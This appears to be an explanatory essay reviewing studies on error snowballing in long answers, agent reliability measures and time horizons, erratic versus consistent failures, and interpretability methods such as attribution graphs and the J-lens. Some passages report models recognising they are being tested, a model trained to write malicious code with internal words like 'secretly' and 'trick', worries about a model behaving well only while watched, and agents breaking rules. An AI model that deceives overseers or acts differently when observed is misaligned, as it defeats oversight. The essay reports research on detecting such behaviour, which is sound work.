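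This suggests that a few unlucky draws cause many of the errors. Increasing the variance brought no clear improvement in the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have helped. But Chakrabarti tested those four models on only about 20 answers each and picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method also needs a stronger model at every step, so Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling and not a usable technique. The result also doesn't show that the problem grows with model size, since the reduction was about 60% for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

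A further experiment changed only the tokens between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every answer used for comparison already contained a second false claim, so a fresh attempt could only match it or improve on it. In the table above, Qwen3-8B avoids a second false claim half the time without the intervention, while the intervention prevented 33% or 39% of them, depending on its strength.

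### Errors that uncertainty checks miss

If a model regains its confidence after a false claim, checks that rely on its uncertainty should work less well on the false claims that follow. Chakrabarti tested this with semantic entropy, a method that generates many answers to the same prompt and measures how much they differ in meaning. Across four Qwen3 models, the score was 28% to 34% lower for later claims in a run of false claims than for the first. There were also nearly four times as many later claims (10,900) as first ones (2,858).

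This finding bears directly on the share of errors that escape detection, and it doesn't depend on the disputed growth figures. A developer who relies on such a detector would get the weakest warnings about most of these errors. It's unclear how many more the detector would miss, because Chakrabarti doesn't report its scores for true claims, which might also be lower late in an answer. The lower scores may also have a simpler cause. The method counts the other answers as agreeing if none of them mentions a claim, and answers that never made the original mistake may not mention the later claim.

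### Running out of facts

Long answers can get worse even when early errors don't cause later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. In biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% in those of about 500 words. The longer biographies had 1.7 times the error rate. If the number of claims is proportional to length, they contained nearly nine times as many errors, mostly because they were five times as long.

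To test whether early errors caused later ones, Zhao and colleagues changed correct opening sentences of biographies into false ones, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birthday by a day and a year. When GPT-4o continued from the false openings, the rest of the text was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original openings. An error made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, but the effect soon disappeared.

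The researchers think the model uses its highest-confidence facts first and then has to fill the remaining space with lower-confidence ones. When they asked for 200 words on each of two parts of someone's life in a single answer, accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than when they asked for 400 words on each part separately. The topics and the length of each answer were the same, but the model had to say less about each topic.

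This could also explain much of the decline Chakrabarti found. A large model has more good facts to put at the start than the small model, which has almost none, so the large model's accuracy can drop further when those facts run out. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only one model, and a wrong birthday may be a poor test of snowballing because little else in a biography depends on it. A wrong profession might lead to more errors later in the answer.

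The remedy depends on the cause. If the model has run out of facts, a shorter answer or a search would help. If an early mistake is causing later ones, someone has to find and remove that mistake.

### Whether reasoning stops the spread

Chakrabarti ran every model with its reasoning mode turned off. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this matters. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named the words in turn and asked for a running total. They planted errors in some of the earlier totals in the conversation. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made, and increasing model size did not fix this. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by the earlier mistakes.

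Larger models nevertheless completed more steps before failing, even without reasoning. As in Chakrabarti's data, a model can be sensitive to its own errors and still do better overall because it makes fewer of them. (How often agents fail on long tasks is a separate question from whether an answer gets worse as it goes on.)

Reasoning is not a complete cure. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check the solutions before writing their own. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution had the following effect:

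| Model | Accuracy with no draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% |

The strongest models lost least, the opposite of what Chakrabarti's argument would suggest. But the problems were easy for those models, and GPT-5 lost about 6 points on a similar set from 2025. Even telling the open models clearly that the draft was wrong usually didn't eliminate the loss. In a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, their new attempts were still structured like the failed one. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own work, while a majority vote among its independent attempts became more accurate.

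Recent commercial models also vary in how often they repeat earlier errors. Fan and colleagues found that the share of wrong references that recurred in later turns ranged from 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

### False statements supplied to the model

A model may also receive a false statement from a document, a user or another model. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests the effect of such statements with 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question appears with a true statement and, separately, with several false ones. In one question, the model must pick which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point, and the false statement is that branching raises an alcohol's boiling point. The 18 models lost 7.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the stronger ones generally lost more.

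A model with few correct answers has few to lose, so the fair test is what share of them it loses.

| Model | Accuracy with true statement | Accuracy with false statement | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.5% | 41.0% | 7.5 | 15% |
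| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 31.9% | 2.3 | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.4% | 40.9% | 7.5 | 15% |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.3% | 22.4% | 9.9 | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.5% | 48.3% | 7.2 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% |

Starting accuracy explains the whole trend in the Qwen2.5 family, where both models lose about the same share of it. It doesn't explain the trend in Qwen3, where the 8B and 32B models start within 3 points of each other but the larger one loses three times as much. The loss rises similarly with size in Llama-3.1. Weak models can be just as vulnerable, though, since GLM-4-9B loses a larger share than GPT-5.2.

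GPT-5.2 is the most troubling case because its ranking changes. It is the most accurate of the 18 models when the added statement is true, but when the statement is false it does worse than GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model. Its answers averaged only about 45 tokens and explicitly corrected the false statement in fewer than 4% of cases, so it may have done little reasoning. Qwen3-235B corrected 39% of the false statements, compared with 26% for Qwen3-8B, yet larger models in that family still lose more accuracy. Part of the loss may reflect the absence of true information rather than harm from the false statement, because *PHRBENCH* measures the loss against answers given with a true statement. A model that makes better use of true information will therefore also appear to lose more without it.

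Neither *PHRBENCH* nor Chakrabarti's preprint establishes a trend for frontier models. Chakrabarti's largest model has 32 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. The newest model in *PHRBENCH* dates from December 2025, and companies don't publish the sizes of the commercial models it includes, so those models can't be ranked by size. A better test would be to give several generations of frontier models the same long assignments, with reasoning and search switched on, and count the false claims in each part of the answer.

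## Do AI agents become reliable as fast as they become able?

An AI agent carries out its own decisions, so a mistake can do harm before anyone has checked it. Whether agents become reliable as fast as they become able depends on the kind of reliability. On well-defined software tasks, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time seems to be growing about as fast as the length they complete 50% of the time. Agents have improved much less at getting the same result when they repeat a task, and on open-ended tasks they have barely improved at recognising which of their attempts have failed.

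### What an average success rate hides

An agent does a job in steps, such as searching a database, reading the result and changing a record. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the job. Its chance of finishing a 100-step job is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 80% of such jobs, it has to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
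|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A test of short tasks therefore makes agents look more alike than they are on long tasks. Real agents do better than the table predicts when they notice a mistake and fix it, and worse when an early mistake misleads them later. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

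An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Suppose Agent A always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100, while Agent B has a 60% chance of completing each one. Both average 60%. If each agent attempts every task five times, Agent A completes 60 tasks all five times. Agent B completes about 99 at least once, but only about 8 all five times.

### Twelve measures of reliability

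*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) develops measures of such differences and groups them under four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed |
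| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into another |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and so on between runs, relative to the mean |
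| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change ÷ normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure, across all such pairs |
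| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it breaks one |

Agent A scores 1 on outcome consistency because it always succeeds or always fails at a given task, while Agent B scores 0.04. The robustness ratios can't exceed 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under bad conditions.

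The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. Safety is scored separately, as 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99 on safety, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average, which would hide such rare disasters.

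They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

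Each agent attempted every task five times, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five times, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each attempt, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

### Structured and open-ended tasks

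Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA over 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where it was also less closely related to accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of the tasks may explain the difference. On τ-bench, an airline agent has a limited set of possible actions, and the database always responds to them the same way. A GAIA agent works on the open web, where one misreading can send it on a completely different search. Rewording the instructions made little difference to most leading models on τ-bench, but on GAIA it sharply reduced the accuracy of several.

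Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to tackle a task. Agents tended to take similar actions in each run but in a different order.

Newer models' stated confidence matches their average success rate more closely, especially in the Claude family. But a close match on average doesn't show which attempts failed. Newer models are generally better at telling their own successes from failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest are worse.

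Despite the improvement on τ-bench, most agents there are still severely overconfident. For most of them, setting aside the least confident attempts improved accuracy no more than setting aside attempts at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. An airline therefore couldn't use most agents' confidence to decide which refunds a clerk should check, so more errors would go uncaught.

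Safety improved the most clearly. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the results, adds that the same agent can be reliable on open-ended reasoning but struggle with customer service, or the reverse.

### What the correlations cannot show

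Accuracy and the reliability score both run from 0 to 1, but as with indices of capability and control, a shared range doesn't make their growth comparable. If accuracy rises by 0.30 and reliability by 0.05, the gain in reliability could still reduce harm more.

The overall score's trend also depends on how the score combines the measures. Most models already score near the maximum for handling faults and changes in the environment, so two-ninths of the overall score has little room to rise. Another two-ninths measures whether the agent uses similar actions and resources each time, which hardly matters to a customer who gets the right refund. Outcome consistency makes up only one-ninth, and the score excludes safety.

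Outcome consistency can even fall when an agent improves, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Suppose an old agent always fails at 70 tasks out of 100 and succeeds half the time at the other 30. Its consistency score is 0.70. A new agent that always succeeds at 60 tasks and succeeds half the time at the other 40 scores only 0.60, although it succeeds far more often overall.

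The Brier score often has the opposite bias. An agent that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91, although neither agent's reported confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. Greater accuracy alone can therefore raise the overall score, which makes the flat trend on GAIA harder to dismiss.

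The sample is also small. Each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the score on τ-bench, and the researchers used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark. The 15 models differ in size, price and training as well as release date, so a correlation can't show whether greater capability makes agents more reliable or developers trained some models specifically for reliability. The two benchmarks also differ in more than openness, so comparing them can't prove that openness held reliability back on GAIA.

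These objections apply mainly to the trend. They leave intact the more direct findings that current agents often fail at tasks they have completed before, and that their confidence poorly predicts which attempts failed.

### Success at 50% and at 80%

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet suit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what jobs agents will do, or under what conditions they will do them. METR avoids the problem by fixing all three in its tests, but its tasks are tidier than real work. Its 80% time horizon comes close to the traditional definition.

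METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons followed a similar trend to 50% horizons but were roughly five times shorter. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, a ratio of about 11.

If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon would be about 3 times its 80% horizon. Its chance of completing a t-minute task would be e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate, so the 50% horizon would be 0.693/λ and the 80% horizon 0.223/λ. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 11 means that it failed at more short tasks, or succeeded at more long ones, than it would have at a constant failure rate.

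One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agent A, which never varies, could therefore have just as large a gap between the two horizons, so a large gap is not evidence of erratic behaviour.

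The ratio of 11 is also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the longer horizon ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. If METR's March correction had cut that horizon by the maximum 20% and left the shorter one unchanged, the ratio would have been about 9.

METR describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as "very similar" and expects the same at higher levels. Any comparison of their doubling times has to use the same period for both, because growth has sped up. METR's doubling time for the 50% horizon is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. An 80% doubling time measured since 2019 would look slow next to a 50% doubling time measured since 2024, even if the two horizons had always grown at the same rate.

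Bengio and colleagues judge that agents can now "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" probably means about four times out of five, since half an hour is close to Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon. Task length at least tripled in a year, so it doubled at least every seven or eight months. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which suggests that much of this gain was easy. Bengio and colleagues also call performance "jagged", since leading systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks and struggle to recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

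The 80% horizon has since grown beyond that easy range. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, about seven times Claude Opus 4.5's, though on a newer set of tasks. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, the most METR's tasks could reliably measure, so the ratio between the two horizons was at least 5. The ratio would still be 11 if the true 50% horizon were 33 hours, so these results can't show whether the gap has narrowed. The 80% horizon is probably the better guide to recent progress because it still falls within the range the tasks cover.

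If both horizons double at the same pace, agents are keeping up with a fixed standard of reliability, even though the gap between the horizons remains large. The number of failures then depends on the tasks people give them. Suppose a company keeps using an agent for 27-minute tasks. With the slope that fits Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons, each doubling of the horizons multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, so the success rate would rise from 80% to 86% after one doubling and to 93% after three. If the company instead doubled the length of the tasks each time the horizons doubled, the agent would still fail at one task in five, and each failure would affect a longer task.

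An 80% success rate is also far too low for unattended work where mistakes are serious. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolation doesn't help much because the estimate depends heavily on the method. Extending the curve through Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate that matches its 50% horizon gives about 4 minutes.

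The two horizons might also grow more slowly outside METR's usual tasks. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Naam reports slow growth at the 80% level on OpenAI's real research work. He compares this growth with forecasts, so it is unclear whether reliability lagged behind capability or both grew slowly.

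METR's November update found a similar divide between coding and tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make models better at coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, but this is harder where success is unclear or takes a long time to confirm. That could also help explain the contrast between τ-bench and GAIA, but it can't be the whole explanation because GAIA's questions have checkable answers.

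### Whether failures become more erratic

An agent that fails differently each time poses a different problem from one that repeats the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into

error = bias² + variance

where bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Chakrabarti used the same words for disagreement with a stronger model, but here the comparison is with the correct answer. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

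The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Failures became less coherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were less coherent but similarly accurate. Longer reasoning may still be a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause, because a model may reason for longer when it is already unsure.

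Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model's mistakes become less erratic. Suppose a small model's error is 0.50 (0.30 bias and 0.20 variance) and a larger model's is 0.20 (0.08 bias and 0.12 variance). Incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, although both bias and variance fall.

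Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is weak evidence against the kind of sabotage that worries Redwood Research, because the tests had known correct answers, and giving a model a wrong answer to a science question doesn't give it a reason to deceive its developers. Hägele and colleagues also warn that bias could come to dominate if developers train models towards the wrong objective.

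Erratic errors are easier to reduce. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Letting models reason longer improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A larger reasoning allowance may give a model more chances to correct itself, so this finding is compatible with the result for unusually long attempts.

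Averaging several attempts works for advice but not for most actions, because an agent can't send a payment ten times and keep the average. A hospital could ask its dosing model the same question ten times and have a doctor review any case where the dose changed. If the model gave the same wrong dose all ten times, this check would miss the error and make the model look more reliable.

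## Do more capable models become harder to understand?

When a model gives the same wrong dose every time, a hospital may need to find out how the model arrived at it. Whether that gets harder as models improve depends on the kind of opacity. Researchers can now trace parts of the computation inside commercial models, but nobody has shown whether the share they can explain is growing or shrinking. Larger models rely heavily on their written reasoning when a task is too long to do without it. On other tasks, more capable models tend to reveal less about what influenced their answers. Developers' disclosure scores fell in 2025, for reasons that seem to have little to do with capability.

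### Finding concepts inside a model

A language model contains layers of artificial neurons, simple units that each produce a number. Reading those numbers directly reveals little because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the neurons. It receives the same internal signals and has to reproduce the neurons' output, but it uses a much larger set of units called features. Training minimises

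reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If λ were zero, the transcoder could copy the neurons closely while activating so many features at once that nobody could read them. If λ were very high, it would activate few features and copy badly. With a suitable value, only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many of them respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight model at the time, had 30 million features.

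### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features combined to produce a particular token. Each arrow from one feature to another has a weight,

A = a × w

where a is how active the first feature is and w is the strength of its connection to the second on that prompt. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose "Texas" contributes 3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", "say a capital" contributes 2, and everything else contributes −1. The total input is then 4. (The numbers are invented.)

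This simple addition works only because the researchers hold part of the model fixed, including its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The graph can therefore show what information moved but not why. The researchers also add uninterpretable "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and a person groups related features by hand.

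*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Because the graph describes the imitation, the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. Claude named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with California ones.

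### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they understood only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the prompts and judged the results of a tool they had built themselves, so the share could be quite different for a hospital's prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues give a more objective figure for a small 18-layer model. When they replaced its neurons with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test excluded the easiest tokens. But matching the output doesn't prove that the transcoder computed it the same way, so the researchers also need experiments like the one with California.

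Adding features improved the match, so developers can improve the imitation by spending more on it. Amodei worries about whether they can do so quickly enough.

### Tracing a hallucination to its cause

The method has already explained one way hallucinations arise. Anthropic's researchers used it to find the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Known entity" features suppress this refusal when a name is familiar, sometimes wrongly. One reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model can't answer a question about him, and the model then guesses.

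A more capable model recognises more names, which could give this mechanism more chances to misfire, but it has also learned more about each one. The graphs don't show which effect is larger, but they do let developers look specifically for cases where the model recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact.

The mechanism isn't limited to large commercial models either, since researchers have found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. But it explains only one kind of hallucination. It would not explain why a dosing model ignored a patient's kidney test, because that model already had the information it needed.

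### Words a model has in mind but does not write

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduces a less compute-intensive way to read a model's internal state, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change in the internal state at each layer would alter the model's later output, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. The averages show which words a given internal state makes the model more likely to output, whether or not it ever outputs them. Reading a layer takes one matrix multiplication and produces a ranked list of words.

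When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

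Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a small part of the brain's activity that is available to many processes at once. The readable part of Claude's activity is also small, never more than 10% of the variation in the internal state at any layer, but it has a disproportionate effect on its answers. In one experiment, Claude had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split its representation of each item into a part the lens could read, which held only 6% to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. When they swapped the readable part for another item's, the new item moved into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

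This helps anyone who wants to inspect deliberate reasoning, but much of what a model does bypasses the readable part. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

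The lens had shown "Spanish" in both cases, so a word's presence doesn't prove that it influenced the output. If the lens showed "kidney" while a model was choosing a dose, a hospital still wouldn't know whether the kidney result had affected the dose. To find out, it would have to change the internal pattern for "kidney" and see whether the dose changed.

The lens may be more useful for catching deception. In safety evaluations, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when Claude's output gave no sign that the model had recognised a test. In a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". This partly answers Amodei's worry that a deceitful model would behave well while people watched. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring these words is enough. A harmful habit made automatic by training might bypass the readable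 part, as continuing the Spanish passage did. The basic lens can also name only concepts that fit in a single token.

### Whether the tools keep up with larger models

Two studies from 2023 gave little reason to expect larger models to be easier to interpret. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons in smaller language models, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Scores tended to be lower for neurons from larger models. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could interpret units in nine image-recognition models and found no benefit from greater size or more training data. Both studies looked mainly at individual neurons, so their results may not apply to newer methods, which analyze features instead.

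There is some evidence that the concepts inside more capable models are easier to recognise. Anthropic described the features it found in an early toy model as rather superficial, while those in Claude Sonnet were more abstract and responded to the same thing in several languages and in images. One feature that responds to every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge is probably easier to label than a dozen that each respond to one phrase, although a larger model also has more features to label.

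The J-lens allows a rough comparison between models of different sizes. In 50 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens therefore worked at least as well on the larger models, though with only 50 questions, a gap of 16 percentage points could easily be chance.

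Larger models were also generally better at representing a concept internally while writing about something else. For example, Claude could evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". More capable models seem able to do more reasoning that never appears in their text, though researchers with access to the model can see some of it. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace changes with a model's size.

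Outsiders can check these methods only on models whose parameters are available. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. A separate explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model. A hospital that uses a commercial model without access to its parameters can't apply these methods and has to rely on what the model writes.

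### When the answer depends on the written steps

Reading a chain of thought is a good way to find the source of an error only if the answer depends on what the chain contains. This dependence is hard to test on ordinary questions because nobody knows what the correct intermediate reasoning inside the model would be. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, avoids the problem with a task where each step has one correct result.

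Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D. The model receives a list of swaps and writes down the contents of all the boxes after each swap. If the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, the order becomes B, A, C, D. Xin replaces one of the orders the model wrote with a wrong but possible one, such as D, A, C, B, and lets the model continue. If the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the altered step will write D, A, B, C. A model that has kept track internally could ignore the alteration and write the correct order, B, A, D, C.

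Xin tested 25 open models on 1,800 problems with 2 to 24 swaps. The table shows the results for the chat-trained Qwen3 models.

| Qwen3 model | Own steps correct up to the altered one | Followed the altered step | Followed it when own steps were correct | Correct without writing steps (2 swaps) | Correct without writing steps (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% | 43.5% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
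| 1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| 4B | 96.2% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 46.3% | 4.8% |
| 8B | 88.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 44.7% | 5.1% |
| 14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 58.3% | 3.9% |

Models with and without chat training followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97% to 100% of the time at 14 billion. Larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models also followed it more often than smaller ones. At 4 billion parameters and above, chat training changed the rate by no more than about 3 percentage points.

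Xin concludes that larger models depend more on their written steps, but much of this trend reflects differences in skill. A model counts as following an altered step only if it carries out all the remaining swaps correctly, which the smallest model usually can't do. Across the 25 models, the rate of following the altered step had a correlation of 0.99 with how often the models got the steps right in the first place. Xin tries to allow for this by counting only problems on which the model's own steps were correct up to the alteration. That raises the smallest model's rate from 17.8% to 43.5%, but the model can still make a mistake after the alteration, so the adjusted rate also partly measures skill.

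If the smallest model had been ignoring its written steps, it should often have returned to the correct order. It did so only 3% of the time, and usually produced a different wrong order or something unreadable. No model returned to the correct order more than 6% of the time. It is safer to conclude that none of the models could reliably reach the correct order independently of their written steps, and that the larger ones followed those steps more competently.

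The reason is in the last column. Without written steps, no model did clearly better than random guessing (4.2%) on problems with four or more swaps. The answers to such problems therefore depend on the chain of thought, which a person can check. But larger models were better at solving two-swap problems without written steps. If that ability extends to longer problems, the steps could become optional there too.

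### Why other studies found the opposite

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested models with altered reasoning and found that larger models depended less on their chains of thought on many tasks. Xin thinks both results can be right. A model that can solve a problem internally may reach the same answer whatever the chain contains, while one that can't needs the chain to hold the intermediate results. Larger models can solve more problems internally, so their answers to those problems should depend less on the chain.

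The J-lens experiments fit this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the readable part of Claude's internal state while it worked on school mathematics problems. Claude's accuracy fell much less when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly, probably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

Choosing a standard dose for one patient takes few steps, so a strong model may be able to do it without writing anything. The four lines of reasoning it shows the doctor could then have little to do with its answer. An agent that spends hours reconciling a hospital's drug records probably can't keep everything in its internal state, so its notes should be more informative. As models improve, more tasks will become easy enough that they may not need to write anything to do them. The overall effect on the people checking the models' work depends on whether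 users give models harder tasks at the same rate.

A model can depend on its written steps and still correct some of the mistakes in them, so altering a step should not always change the answer. Xin, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted errors into mathematical reasoning and found that larger models lost much less accuracy. In their tests, the original problem often contained enough information to expose the error, so a good model could recalculate. By contrast, the altered box order looks normal, and a model could detect it only by redoing every earlier swap.

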